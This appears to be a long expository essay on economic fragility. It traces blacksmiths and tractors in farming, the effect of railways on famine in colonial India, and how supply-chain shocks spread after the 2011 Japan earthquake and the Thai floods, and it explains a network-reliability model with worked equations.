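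The manufacturing census listed 7,504 blacksmith shops in 1860, with about two workers each. Their share of all manufacturing establishments fell from 8% in 1850 to 5% in 1860, then rose to nearly 10% in 1870. The rise probably doesn't reflect much of a revival, because the census left out shops that produced less than $500 worth of goods a year, and inflation during the Civil War pushed many small shops over that threshold. With the threshold adjusted for prices, the share in 1870 was lower than in 1850.

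The population census gives a clearer picture because it asked people their occupation, and so included smiths with even the smallest shops. It counted about 142,000 blacksmiths in 1870 (one for every 270 Americans), 226,000 in 1900 (one for every 340) and 124,000 in 1930 (about one for every 1,000). The steep fall came with the car and the tractor, long after factories had taken over making nails and ploughs. The drop in numbers overstates the loss of local repair, since many smiths turned their shops into garages.

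### Tractors and electricity

The number of tractors on American farms rose from about 250,000 in 1920 to about 2.4 million in 1945, and by the mid-1950s tractors outnumbered horses and mules. A farm can grow the oats and hay its horses eat and breed their replacements, but it depends on refineries for tractor fuel and factories for parts. But around 1915 roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for working animals, and tractors freed most of it to grow food for people. Butler's point about steam applies here too, since a population that relies on that food can't easily return the land to growing feed for horses.

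A handy farmer could repair an early tractor, and a smith or garage could usually make a simple part for it. Modern tractors have electronic controls, and some faults can't be diagnosed without the manufacturer's software. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere & Company, the firm founded by the blacksmith John Deere, alleging that it gave the full version of its repair software only to its own dealers. Deere denied breaking the law. Such a restriction makes repairs slower and more expensive, even when the broken part is cheap and a competent mechanic is nearby.

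Electricity reached farms at about the same time as tractors. About one American farm in ten had mains power in 1935, when the federal government set up an agency to finance rural lines, and more than nine in ten had it by the mid-1950s. Local electricians can repair a farm's motors and wiring, but not the power station that supplies it. Mains electricity also isn't stored on the farm, so when the line fails, everything on it stops at once unless the farm has batteries or a generator with fuel.

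Hand work can't replace machines for long. Suppose a dairy farmer has 200 cows to milk twice a day, and a practised person can milk eight an hour by hand. That comes to 50 hours of milking every day, or ten hours each for five people. The farmer probably employs one or two people and may never have milked a cow by hand. In 1900 a farm with 200 cows would have had enough people to milk them, and most farms had far fewer cows.

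### Ploughing a field in 1800, 1900 and today

In 1800 an English farmer with two horses and one ploughman could plough about an acre a day. The farm grew the horses' feed. The farmer needed a smith to sharpen the share and replace the horseshoes, and occasionally a harness-maker, and the smith needed iron. Without the village smith, the share would have gone blunt within a week or two, but the farmer could have taken it to the next village. If no new iron had reached the district, the smiths could have worked from scrap, and ploughing could probably have gone on for several years.

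Some farmers gave up part of this independence after 1803, when Robert Ransome, an ironfounder in Ipswich, patented a cast-iron ploughshare that sharpened itself as it wore. It saved many trips to the smithy, but cast iron cracks under the hammer, so no smith could rebuild a worn share and the farmer had to buy another.

By 1900 the farmer had probably bought his whole plough from a factory, with a share he could unbolt and replace. His horses still ate home-grown feed, and the village still had a smith, who now nailed on factory-made shoes. If the factories had stopped, a farmer with a few spare shares could have finished the season without much difficulty. After that, the smith would have had to forge substitutes from scrap. Ploughing would have become slower and worse, but it could have continued for a year or two, and perhaps much longer.

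Today one person with a large tractor can plough about ten hectares (25 acres) a day. Ploughing uses roughly 20 litres of diesel per hectare, and more on heavy clay, so a farm with 200 hectares to plough needs 4,000 litres. If deliveries stop when the tank holds 2,500 litres, the fuel will run out after 125 hectares, less than two weeks' work. A failed control unit could stop the tractor on the first morning if the dealer had no replacement.

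These figures are rounded, and the farmer has some choices. Sowing straight into the stubble without ploughing can save more than half the fuel, though it leaves more weeds on some land. Going back to horses would take years, because few heavy horses remain and a foal needs about three years before it can do steady work. The farm would need twelve or thirteen pairs of trained horses, and a ploughman for each pair, to plough 200 hectares in forty days.

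These last figures show most of the change in fragility. The farmer of 1800 also relied on materials from far away, but his stocks lasted for years and someone nearby could improvise a repair. The modern farmer works 25 times as much land in a day and has about two weeks to find more fuel.

### Where dependence fell

Farmers now depend much less on any one person or machine. In 1800, a smith who drank or died without an apprentice could delay ploughing for the whole village. A modern farmer who falls out with one dealer can usually find another within an hour's drive, or order the part from a warehouse. A neighbour's tractor can also do the work of a broken one, whereas in 1800 every horse in the parish was busy in the same few weeks.

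Local, scattered supply could also fail everywhere at once. In the autumn of 1872, influenza spread among horses from Ontario across most of North America. Thousands of farmers bred horses and fed them from nearby fields, yet streetcars and deliveries stopped in one city after another. When fire broke out in Boston that November, firemen had to drag some of their engines by hand. Most horses recovered within a few weeks, which limited the disruption.

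The greatest benefit was that people no longer depended on a single local harvest. In 1800 inland villages ate mainly what their own district grew, and carting grain a long way by road was so expensive that people could go hungry while there was a surplus a hundred miles away. By 1900 railways and steamships were bringing Britain most of its wheat from abroad. A wet August in Suffolk could still ruin a farmer, but it no longer threatened his neighbours with hunger. Britain now depended on shipping, however, and in 1917 German submarines threatened the country with hunger by attacking the ships that supplied it.

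## Railways and famine in colonial India

Most people in nineteenth-century India ate grain from their own district, and when the rain failed, many starved. *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks* (Burgess and Donaldson, 2010) cites an estimate of 15 to 30 million famine deaths between 1875 and 1919. During the same period, the colonial government extended railways to nearly every part of the country, so that trains could carry grain to districts that lacked it. Peacetime famine had almost disappeared by the time the network was complete. Historians and economists disagree about how much the railways contributed to this decline, and some argue that trains made famines worse by carrying grain away from hungry people.

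### Living on local rain

About seven in ten Indian workers farmed in 1901, and only 12% of cultivated land was irrigated in 1885, according to Burgess and Donaldson (2012), *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility*. A district had thousands of small farms close to the people who ate their produce, so the loss of any one farm hardly mattered. But the farms all depended on the same monsoon, so they failed together even though they were separate suppliers.

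Famine or scarcity in any one year rarely covered an area larger than a single British province, about a fifteenth of colonial India, so there was usually food elsewhere, but it was difficult to move. A bullock covered 10 to 30 kilometres a day, according to Burgess and Donaldson's slides, *How Does Trade Openness Affect Real Income Volatility*, so grain from 500 kilometres away took between two and seven weeks to arrive. The animals also needed fodder and water along the road, which were scarce in a drought.

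Stored grain could feed people during the wait. But Davis (2002), in *The Origins of the Third World*, argues that by the 1870s merchants' stores had largely replaced the reserves that households and villages once kept. Families without grain then had to buy it, but money was also scarce in a drought. Farm labourers lost their wages as soon as there was no crop to tend, just as food prices rose. Hunger weakened people, and diseases such as malaria and cholera killed many of them.

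In the drought that began in southern India in 1876, peasants sold their bullocks, their tools and even the thatch from their roofs to survive the first year. They still knew how to farm, but these sales made it hard to start again when the rain returned. A little rain fell in the spring of 1877, but Davis reports that peasants no longer had the means to sow emergency crops. When the drought broke in 1878, some families pulled the ploughs themselves.

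### Comparing districts before and after the railway

A train could carry grain about 600 kilometres in a day, at less than a quarter of the cost of road transport. Because the lines reached different districts in different years, Burgess and Donaldson could compare the effects of poor rain in the same district before and after its railway came. They used records from 239 districts, with prices for 17 crops from 1861 to 1930 and figures for farm incomes and deaths starting in 1870. The price data are unusually good for the period because officials visited the largest markets in each district every two weeks.

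For incomes and deaths, their basic equation is:

log *Y* = district effect + year effect + *a* × rail + *b* × rain + *c* × (rail × rain)

*Y* is the outcome, such as the death rate. *Rail* is 0 until a line enters the district and 1 afterwards, and *rain* is the year's rainfall in metres. The district effect removes permanent differences, such as poor soil, and the year effect removes anything that affected all districts equally in a given year. The response to rain is therefore *b* before the railway and *b* + *c* after it. The price analysis compares different crops within the same district and year, using the rain that fell while each crop was in the ground.

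Their estimates imply the following effects when a district gets 30 centimetres less rain than usual:

| Outcome | Without a railway | With a railway |
|---|---|---|
| Crop prices | up 14% | up 0.4% |
| Farm income in money (nominal) | down 24% | down 42% |
| Farm income adjusted for prices (real) | down 45% | down 16% |
| Death rate | up 3.6% | up 0.6% |

The railway made prices steadier but money incomes less steady. Suppose a farmer normally harvests 100 sacks of grain and sells them at one rupee each. A drought cuts the harvest to 60 sacks. In an isolated district, scarcity might push the price up to 1.50 rupees, so the farmer still earns 90 rupees. With a railway, grain arrives from elsewhere and the price stays close to one rupee, so he earns only about 60. Without the railway, the higher price partly made up for his smaller harvest, at the expense of everyone who had to buy grain.

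In both cases the farmer's earnings would buy 60 sacks, so the railway gives no direct help to someone who grows and eats only one crop. It helps people who buy food. A weaver with ten rupees could buy ten sacks in the connected district but fewer than seven in the isolated one. It also helps farmers whose crops don't all fail together, because they can sell a crop that survived and buy the one that failed.

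The size of the gain in real income is doubtful. Real income is money income divided by prices, so if a shortage of rain barely moved prices after the railway came, both kinds of income should have fallen by about 42%. The estimated fall in real income is 16%. The different method for prices may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Earlier estimates in Burgess and Donaldson's slides are more consistent with each other. In these, the same shortage of rain cuts real income by 52% without a railway and 31% with one. Railways made real incomes steadier in both sets of estimates, but the estimated effect is smaller in the earlier set.

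### The effect on deaths

In a district of a million people with a typical recorded death rate of 32 per thousand, a rainfall shortfall of 30 centimetres would have meant about 1,150 extra deaths in a year without a railway and about 190 with one. The coefficient *b*, the effect of rainfall on deaths without a railway, is −0.118 (standard error 0.052), and *c*, the change in that effect with a railway, is 0.098 (standard error 0.044). The 95% confidence interval for *c* runs from about 0.01 to 0.18. Railways very probably saved lives in dry years, but they may have removed anywhere from a tenth of the effect of poor rain to all of it.

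Village headmen or watchmen compiled most of the death records, which were incomplete and probably missed even more deaths than usual during famines. But recorded deaths from plague, smallpox and accidents, which should not depend much on the harvest, did not vary with rainfall, with or without a railway. This makes it less likely that flaws in the records explain the main result.

An average over all dry years may also understate what happened in the worst ones. In their 2010 study, Burgess and Donaldson measured famine directly, using a historian's descriptions to score 125 districts each year from 0 (no reported scarcity) to 3 (severe famine). The estimated effect of rain on this score was 84% smaller once a district had a railway. The remaining effect was small and only weakly distinguishable from zero (p = 0.076).

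Railways made the death rate steadier, but it remained high. Between the start and end of the data, its typical variation over five years roughly halved, while the recorded average rose from 31.8 to 35.4 per thousand, possibly because registration improved. *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, a reply to a defence of British policy, points out that Indian death rates stayed very high by international standards into the 1940s. This is a serious criticism of colonial rule, but it is compatible with the finding that drought had become less deadly.

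### How far trade explains the result

The government did not choose railway routes at random, and if it favoured districts that were already becoming richer or healthier, the comparison would overstate the railways' benefits. Donaldson, in *Railroads and the Raj*, tested for this using lines that were approved and surveyed but never built. These had no effect on farm income, whereas the lines that opened raised it by about 18%. The test measured average income rather than deaths in droughts, but it makes favourable placement a less likely explanation.

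Trade records also show that when rain failed in a region, its net exports of farm goods fell, and they fell further if more of its districts had railways. Poor rain in neighbouring districts raised local prices only where a railway connected them. Households in a connected district with a good harvest therefore paid more for food when their neighbours had a drought. The higher price was in effect an insurance premium, since the railway could bring them food when their own rain failed.

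Trains could also have saved lives by carrying workers to places with jobs, or by bringing relief supplies. Burgess and Donaldson think they saved lives mainly through trade in goods. When they control for the share of each district's spending that went to its own produce, the railway's effect on deaths in dry years almost disappears. However, they calculated this share from an economic model because nobody had recorded it, so the test gives their explanation only moderate support.

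*Railroads, economic development and famine prevention* (Donaldson, 2009) finds that new railway lines harmed neighbouring regions that had no railway.

### Grain exports from hungry districts

Mohandas Gandhi argued that railways made famines more frequent, because people sold their grain and merchants sent it wherever prices were highest. Davis makes this case in detail for the famine of 1876 to 1879, which killed 5.5 to 12 million people in India. He describes merchants using the railways to move grain out of drought-stricken districts and hoard it in central depots. The telegraph helped spread price rises to towns where local supplies had not changed. In 1877–78 merchants also exported a record 6.4 million hundredweight of wheat to Europe.

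Those exports were about 325,000 tonnes, enough to feed 1.8 million people for a year at half a kilogram a day. Keeping the wheat in India could have saved many lives if hungry people had received it. It would not have been enough to prevent the famine, since even the lowest estimate of deaths is three times the number of people it could have fed.

Davis also cites official figures showing that the population of the Deccan, the dry interior of southern India, fell by 23% in districts with railways and 21% in districts without them. This is strong evidence that railways did not prevent disaster in the 1870s. It only weakly supports the claim that they made it worse, because the difference is just two percentage points, the districts may have had different amounts of rain, and people who left by train would count towards the loss. Comparing each district with its own past, as Burgess and Donaldson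 did, is a better way to isolate the railway's effect.

In his polemical essay *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines*, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy rejects the argument that food exports caused famines. He relies on a 1987 study in which the economist Martin Ravallion found that India's food exports rose after good harvests and fell after bad ones, so trade tended to steady the country's food supply. This answers the general claim but not the charge about the famine of the 1870s, because poor harvests and high prices in England in 1876–77 drew in wheat from north-western India.

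The north-west had abundant harvests from 1874 to 1876. Merchants sold much of its wheat to England and much of its millet to the famine districts of Bombay and Madras. The millet trade was what supporters of the railways had hoped for, and it presumably kept some people in the south alive. But when the north-west's autumn crops failed, its reserves were gone. Trade had turned local reserves into shared ones, which protected people less well once the drought spread.

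### When people cannot pay

Grain goes to the buyers who offer the most money, and they may not be the hungriest. The economist Amartya Sen built a general theory of famine on this point in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). Sen argued that people starve when they lose their "entitlement" to food, meaning their ability to grow it, buy it or claim it from others. A farm labourer who has lost his wages may starve beside a full grain shop, and if enough of his neighbours are equally poor, the shopkeeper will earn more by sending the grain elsewhere.

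British officials had noticed the same thing. According to a report Davis quotes, Bombay had enough food throughout the famine of 1899–1902, and people suffered chiefly because they lost farm work. In neighbouring Berar, commissioners called the famine "one of high prices rather than of scarcity of food". These officials had a motive to play down shortages, since the government had left the food supply to merchants. Even so, their account is consistent with the loss of wages during a drought.

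Sen's argument still allows that railways gave some relief. They held food prices down, so people could buy more with whatever money they had, but they could not replace lost wages.

European history suggests much the same. England had unusually well-connected grain markets and suffered its last serious famine in the 1620s, while famine killed more than a million people in France in 1693–94. But England also had a national system of poor relief, which helped destitute people buy food, so it is hard to credit markets alone. Ireland is a clearer test. In 1847 it imported several times as much grain as it exported, but people kept dying because they had lost their potato crop and couldn't afford other food.

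### Relief policy in the same years

Lord Lytton, the viceroy during the famine of the 1870s, forbade officials to interfere with food prices. He expected high prices to attract supplies, drawing on Adam Smith's defence of the grain trade. After the famine, a government commission recommended building railways to famine-prone districts. The government also drew up famine codes, which told local officials how to recognise a famine and provided paid work for people in need. Roy lists these codes among several improvements, along with canals, cleaner water and cholera control.

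These changes could have reduced famine deaths just as the railways were spreading. Burgess and Donaldson tested this by allowing the effect of rain on famine to change steadily over time in every district, whether or not it had a railway. Their estimate of the railways' protection fell only slightly, from 1.85 to 1.73, so gradual national progress can't explain much of the result. But a steady trend doesn't describe a sudden change in policy well, and relief may have improved most in the districts that trains could reach.

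Burgess and Donaldson also say that the government kept strictly to non-intervention throughout the period, which seems too strong given the famine codes. Relief and railways probably worked best together, because relief wages gave people money to buy food and trains kept food in the shops.

### Bengal in 1943

Bengal had plenty of railways in 1943, yet between two and three million people died there in a famine. Burgess and Donaldson treat the famine as a wartime exception. The war effort was using much of the province's railway capacity, and a plant disease had damaged the rice crop. Japan had also captured Burma, a major supplier of rice, in early 1942, though Sen disputes how much this mattered.

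Sellers elsewhere in India could not freely make up the difference. Several provinces restricted grain exports to protect their own people, which is the danger Smith saw for small states with hungry neighbours. In coastal Bengal, officials had removed or destroyed thousands of boats to keep them from an invading army, which made it harder to move rice by water. Wartime spending made the price of rice rise far faster than the earnings of farm labourers, fishermen and village craftsmen. Many workers in Calcutta got cheap rice through their employers, and most of the dead came from the countryside.

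The study covers the years up to 1930, so it is fair to call the famine an exception to its statistical findings. That is less reassuring for people who depend on distant suppliers, because war is one of the times they are most likely to need protection.

Trade protects people against local shocks if buyers can pay and sellers are willing to ship. Burgess and Donaldson's method can measure only this kind of protection, because the year effects remove any shock that hit all districts equally. Their results can't show how well railways would protect people in a drought across the whole of India, or in a shock like the fertiliser shock of 2026, which affected farmers in many countries at once. The nearest case in their period was 1877, when India's average rainfall was 30% below normal and millions died even though trains were running.

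## The 2011 earthquake in Japan and how factory losses spread

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan sent a tsunami across 561 square kilometres of land. The disaster killed almost 20,000 people, left more than 2,500 missing and crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The four worst-hit prefectures made only 4.6% of Japan's output. Yet within weeks, factories that had felt no shaking, including some in the United States, were running out of parts. Railways in colonial India had carried grain into districts whose harvests failed, but in 2011 the same kind of link spread a shortage from the damaged area to firms that were otherwise unharmed.

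### The chip factory at Naka

A car contains dozens of microcontrollers, small computer chips that run parts such as the engine, brakes and windows. At the time, the Japanese company Renesas made roughly two fifths of the world's car microcontrollers. Three days after the earthquake, seven of its 22 factories in Japan had stopped (Renesas, 2011). One of the worst hit was at Naka, about 110 kilometres north-east of Tokyo.

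Renesas said its Naka factory made a little under 20% of its microcontrollers. If the share was similar for car microcontrollers, the world had lost about 8% of its supply of them. Carmakers can't easily substitute another microcontroller, because engineers design each control unit around a particular chip, write software for it and test the two together. Approving a different chip can take many months, and a factory with a modest share of all microcontrollers can be the only source of a particular one.

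In a letter that the electronics news site Evertiq published, the company's president estimated that stocks of finished and part-finished chips would cover about 70% of the orders due from Naka by the end of May. That was six to eight weeks of supply if customers had spread their orders evenly. But the production lines stopped for almost twelve weeks, and a chip takes two or three months to pass through a factory, so the stocks were bound to run out before new chips arrived.

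Renesas first hoped to restart part of the factory in July. It said that other companies sent more than 2,000 people to help with the repairs. Renesas also moved some production to outside chipmakers. The two lines resumed mass production on 1 and 6 June. Renesas then expected shipments to return to their previous level by the end of September, more than six months after the earthquake.

Many of these chips went to parts makers such as Denso, which built them into control units for Toyota. Matsuo studied this chain to find out why Toyota took three months to return to its earlier level of production. One difficulty is that a carmaker may buy the same unit from two parts makers and believe it has a backup, when both depend on one chip factory. Toyota still recovered well before Naka's shipments did, presumably because it could draw on stocks, other Renesas factories and outside chipmakers.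 Carmakers faced the same problem on a much larger scale in the chip shortage of 2021.

### Hard drives and the Thai floods

Seven months after the earthquake, floods in Thailand did similar damage to the computer industry. Thailand made about two fifths of the world's hard disk drives, which at the time stored the data in nearly every computer. In October, water covered seven large industrial estates north of Bangkok. It flooded the factories of Western Digital, the largest drive maker, and several owned by Nidec, which made most of the world's drive motors. The Thai factories of Seagate, Western Digital's main rival, stayed dry, but the company still ran short of parts.

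Western Digital shipped about 58 million drives from July to September and 28.5 million from October to December. World shipments fell by nearly 30%, from around 175 million to around 125 million. Shops doubled their prices for many models within a few weeks, while the average price manufacturers charged rose by more than a quarter. The Bank for International Settlements has since used the episode as a comparison for rare earths.

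The shortage affected computer buyers less than these figures suggest. Worldwide personal computer sales in the last quarter of 2011 were only about 1% lower than a year earlier. Computer makers had some drives in stock, and the drive makers probably served their largest customers first, so much of the shortage affected people who wanted a separate drive. They had no cheap substitute, since a solid-state drive cost more than ten times as much for the same capacity.

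Production recovered faster than expected given the state of the factories. Western Digital sent divers into one factory to retrieve equipment, cleaned the equipment, and was making drives again by early December. Worldwide drive shipments had largely recovered by the summer of 2012, although prices took longer to fall.

### Tracing the loss from firm to firm

Naka and the Thai factories are famous because their customers suffered visibly, so we can't use them to estimate how much damage a typical broken supply link does. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) measured this for all of Japan, using records from a credit agency that asks firms to name their suppliers and customers. They had usable accounts for about 750,000 firms. Roughly 21,000 of the firms in the records had head offices in the disaster area.

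They sorted the other firms by how many links separated them from the disaster area. Direct customers were one step away, those firms' customers were two, and so on. They compared each group's sales with those of firms at least five steps away. To avoid mistaking the effects of damaged local roads for those of a parts shortage, they left out every firm based in the four worst-hit prefectures.

In the year after the earthquake, direct customers' sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower than the comparison group's. It was 2.8 points lower for customers' customers and 2.1 points lower four steps away. Suppliers were also affected, because purchases by wrecked factories stopped. Growth was 3.1 points lower for direct suppliers, 2.1 points lower for their suppliers and 1.0 point lower for firms four steps away.

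Firms inside the disaster area grew only 3.3 percentage points less than firms elsewhere in Japan, so their customers seem to have suffered at least as much as they did. But the figures for the two groups aren't quite comparable. The 3.3-point gap understates the direct damage because the comparison group is all firms outside the four prefectures, including many that were themselves short of parts.

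Power cuts could have produced the same pattern, since firms near the disaster area were more likely both to lose electricity and to trade with firms inside it. Firms in western Japan provide a good test because they kept their normal power supply. The western grid runs at 60 hertz and the eastern at 50, and very little power can cross between them. Carvalho and colleagues found a similar pattern of losses among western firms alone. Among firms with a single plant, whose location is certain, growth fell by 2.3 points for both direct customers and direct suppliers. When the researchers replaced the real links with random ones, the effect almost vanished.

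They estimated the national loss with a model of the Japanese economy, which put it at 0.47 percentage points of growth. In a version without links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, the loss was only 0.21 points, so by this estimate the links more than doubled the damage. The estimate is less certain than the comparisons between firms, partly because the records show who traded with whom but not how much they bought.

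The same model forecasts losses from an earthquake that Japan has long expected in Tokai, a manufacturing centre on the Pacific coast between Tokyo and Osaka. Over thirty years, there is a better than even chance of an earthquake that would cut growth by 0.48 points, and at least a one in ten chance of a loss that could reach 2.17 points. A disaster in Tokai could cost much more than the one in 2011 because so many supply chains pass through the region.

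### American factories without Japanese parts

Annual sales don't show what happens in the first few months, when a factory has to manage with whatever supplies it can get. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, studied those months in the United States. They concentrated on the American branches of Japanese companies. Goods from Japan made up about 22% of these branches' input costs, compared with an average of 1% for other firms.

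American customs records showed each firm's monthly imports. Nobody collected monthly output for every firm, so Boehm and colleagues used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in. They compared the Japanese branches with other multinational companies of similar size in similar industries.

The branches' output fell at the same time as their imports of parts, and by about the same percentage. In May 2011 the proxy for output was 53% below its level before the earthquake. Monthly production figures for each car plant confirm this. Japanese carmakers' plants in North America were 59% below trend in May and didn't recover fully until September. Total American manufacturing output fell by about 1%, and output of durable goods by almost 2%.

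Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, the firm must use the inputs in fixed proportions. A car plant that receives half its usual gearboxes can build only half as many cars, however many engines and workers it has. The higher the elasticity, the more easily the plant can make up for the missing gearboxes with other inputs.

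Boehm and colleagues estimated that the Japanese branches had an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between Japanese materials and materials from elsewhere, and only 0.03 between materials in general and their own labour and machinery. Other firms that bought from Japan were a little more flexible, with elasticities of about 0.4 to 0.6 between materials. Economic models usually assume a value of one or more, so they probably understate how much a sudden shortage would cost.

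These low figures may not apply to trade in general, because the branches imported mostly from their own parent companies, which presumably made parts to fit their own designs. The figures also cover only a few months. Carvalho and colleagues used annual sales and estimated an elasticity slightly above one between the inputs a Japanese firm buys from different suppliers. The kinds of goods involved may explain some of the difference between the estimates, but time is the most likely explanation, since a firm that can't replace a part within a few months may find another supplier by the end of the year.

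When a product needs its parts in fixed proportions, a shortage of one part also hurts suppliers the disaster didn't touch. The Japanese branches bought fewer parts from other countries too, because they had no reason to order wheels for cars that had no gearboxes.

### Specialised suppliers

If substitution is what matters, losing a supplier of an unusual input should do more harm than losing a supplier of an ordinary one. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, tested this with 41 natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013. Each lasted less than 30 days and did more than a billion dollars' worth of damage; examples include Hurricane Katrina and the Northridge earthquake. They identified suppliers of about 2,000 large firms from disclosures by American listed companies, which must name any customer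 that accounts for more than 10% of their sales.

When a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points, and the effect was largest about a year later. Barrot and Sauvagnat left out customers within 300 miles of the supplier, so local damage is unlikely to be the cause. The loss also appeared only while the two firms were trading. It was disproportionately large, since these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' production spending. The customers' sales didn't later rise above normal to make up for the loss, which suggests that most of the missed sales were never recovered.

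Barrot and Sauvagnat classed suppliers as specialised or ordinary in three ways. The first was whether the supplier's industry made distinctive products or standard ones traded on an exchange. By this measure, customers lost 5.0 points of growth when a disaster hit a specialised supplier and 0.2 points when it hit an ordinary one. The other two measures used the supplier's research spending and its patents. By both, customers lost 3.9 points when a disaster hit a specialised supplier and about two points when it hit an ordinary one. The first measure strongly supports the theory. The differences on the other two are in the same direction, but their margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be small.

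When a specialised supplier failed, its customers' other suppliers also lost sales, even if they were far from the disaster. They would have gained sales if their products had been substitutes for the failed supplier's.

For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost to a disaster, their customers lost $2.40. That ratio probably doesn't hold for every supplier, since the data include only suppliers with a very large customer. But the data cover many kinds of disasters over 35 years, so they are better evidence about supply chains in general than the earthquake in Japan alone.

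### A model of sudden collapse

Strikes, like natural disasters, can set off a cascade of factory closures. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants led about 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants to close, reducing the company's earnings by $2.83 billion. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) mention this case in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* and ask what would happen if every link in a network became slightly less dependable at the same time.

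In their model, each firm needs *m* special inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. Each link between a firm and a supplier works with probability *x*, independently of the others. A link might fail because a shipment was late, an order was misunderstood or a bank refused credit. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has at least one working link to a supplier that can itself produce. The same condition applies to those suppliers and to their own suppliers, until the chain reaches firms that need only ordinary goods.

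Let *r* be the *reliability* of the network, meaning the share of firms that can produce. The formula takes four steps:

1. A particular supplier delivers if it can produce and the link works, which has probability *xr*.
2. All *n* suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)ⁿ.
3. At least one of them therefore delivers with probability 1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ.
4. The firm needs this to happen for all *m* inputs, so it can produce with probability (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ.

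In a very long chain, a firm is in the same position as its suppliers and must have the same reliability. So *r* has to satisfy

*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ

Zero is always a solution, because nobody can produce if nobody else does. If there are others, the largest is the one that counts.

With two inputs and two possible suppliers for each, the equation for a working network becomes 1/*x* = *y*(2 − *y*)², where *y* = *xr*. The right-hand side has a maximum of 32/27, at *y* = 2/3. If *x* is less than 27/32, or about 0.844, the only solution is therefore zero. At *x* = 27/32, *r* is 64/81, or about 0.79, so reliability drops from about 79% straight to zero when *x* falls below that value.

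The table gives the share of firms that can produce in chains of different lengths.

| Chance that each link works | One stage | Ten stages | Endless chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 96% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 95% | 83% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 88% | under 1% | 0% |

The fall is sudden because backup suppliers become less useful as suppliers fail more often. If two suppliers each fail to deliver one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. If each fails four times in ten, both fail together about one time in six. When supply links are reliable, backups make up for most failures at each stage, and reliability settles at a high level. When the links are slightly less reliable, each stage passes on more failures than it received, so backups help less at the next stage and the losses grow until nothing works.

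The middle column of the table suggests that real networks are less brittle than this, since few products can have many more than ten successive stages at which firms need custom-made inputs. With ten such stages, a fall in *x* from 0.85 to 0.84 reduces output by only four percentage points. A fall to 0.80 cuts output by more than half, which is still a severe response to a small change, but the decline is steep rather than sudden. Japan did not experience a collapse as complete as the model's in 2011 either. Even the firms closest to the disaster lost only a few percentage points of growth over the year.

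### Why firms may spend too little on backup

A firm can make its links more dependable by visiting suppliers, checking unusual orders or finding a second source. The firm weighs what these measures cost against its own profit, but part of the benefit goes to its customers and to their customers. Barrot and Sauvagnat estimate that when a supplier loses a dollar of sales, its customers lose $2.40. The supplier has little reason to count its customers' losses when deciding how well to protect itself.

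Paying suppliers to be more careful is difficult because customers can't easily tell how much care a supplier is taking, and it is even harder to prove in court that the supplier broke a promise to take more.

Elliott and colleagues find that this can leave the whole network at the edge of collapse over a range of costs and profits. If links were much more dependable than they needed to be, each firm could save money by spending less on its own and relying on everyone else's. Competition also discourages this spending, because profits shrink when more rivals can produce, which gives each firm less reason to pay for dependable links. A planner who cared about total output would never leave the network at the edge, since a little more spending there would raise output enormously. Even when firms know a shock may come, their best choices hardly change if it is unlikely enough.

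This account of underinvestment is plausible, and the three empirical studies are consistent with it but don't test it. They measure what happens after a failure and have no data on what firms spent beforehand or should have spent. Some firms do pay for protection. A fire at a Philips chip plant in March 2000 cost the phone maker Ericsson hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and Ericsson later left the mobile phone business. Nokia bought chips from the same plant but quickly switched to other sources and lost far less.

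### Substitutes and stocks

The cliff disappears if firms can buy from whichever suppliers are working. Each firm then faces only the risk that its own orders go wrong, so when links work 80% of the time, 92% of firms can still produce (the "one stage" column of the table). The cliff also disappears if each firm needs only one special input. With two possible suppliers for that input, reliability is (2*x* − 1)/*x*², which is 97% when *x* is 0.85 and declines smoothly to zero as *x* falls to 0.5.

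The number of inputs matters less than how many of them are hard to replace. A factory that buys fifty standard materials on open markets may be safer than one that needs two custom-made parts. This also helps explain why the two disasters of 2011 had such different effects. Drives from different makers were largely interchangeable, so computer makers could bid for whatever the remaining factories produced, and the shortage mainly raised prices. Carmakers that lacked the right chip couldn't use a different one, even if they were willing to pay more.

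In the model, a product on the verge of failing can also bring down stronger ones, because every product that needs it, directly or through other products, will fail along with it. Improving the supply links for a car's other parts doesn't help if the brake controller is the part at risk.

Elliott and colleagues' formula has no term for stocks, but it is easy to add one. Suppose that whenever both suppliers of an input fail, there is a probability *b* that the firm has enough in its warehouse to carry on. With two inputs and two suppliers, the equation becomes

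*r* = (1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *xr*)²)²

If *b* is 0.1, the edge moves only from 0.844 to about 0.819, and the drop there is still almost total. Once *b* reaches 0.25, there is no sudden drop at any value of *x*. An endless chain whose links work 80% of the time would fail completely without stocks, but with *b* at 0.25, 86% of its firms can produce. Reliability still falls steeply if links become much worse than that, but a fairly modest amount of stock, spread across the network, makes it much more stable.

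The calculation treats *b* as fixed, but *b* falls as stocks run down. Renesas's stocks would have kept *b* close to one in a two-week stoppage at Naka, but *b* falls towards zero over several months. The extension also assumes that every firm holds some stock, whereas just-in-time production lowers *b* for many firms at once.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, prices don't affect which firms get scarce goods. A firm either has a working supplier or stops producing. In a real shortage, higher prices direct some of the goods to buyers who can pay more and away from those who can more easily do without, which reduces the loss of output. After the Thai floods, high prices persuaded some people to put off buying a hard drive, which left more for those who couldn't wait. Prices had less of this effect after the earthquake. Boehm and colleagues found little systematic change in the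 prices of imported parts, perhaps because so much of the trade took place inside single companies.

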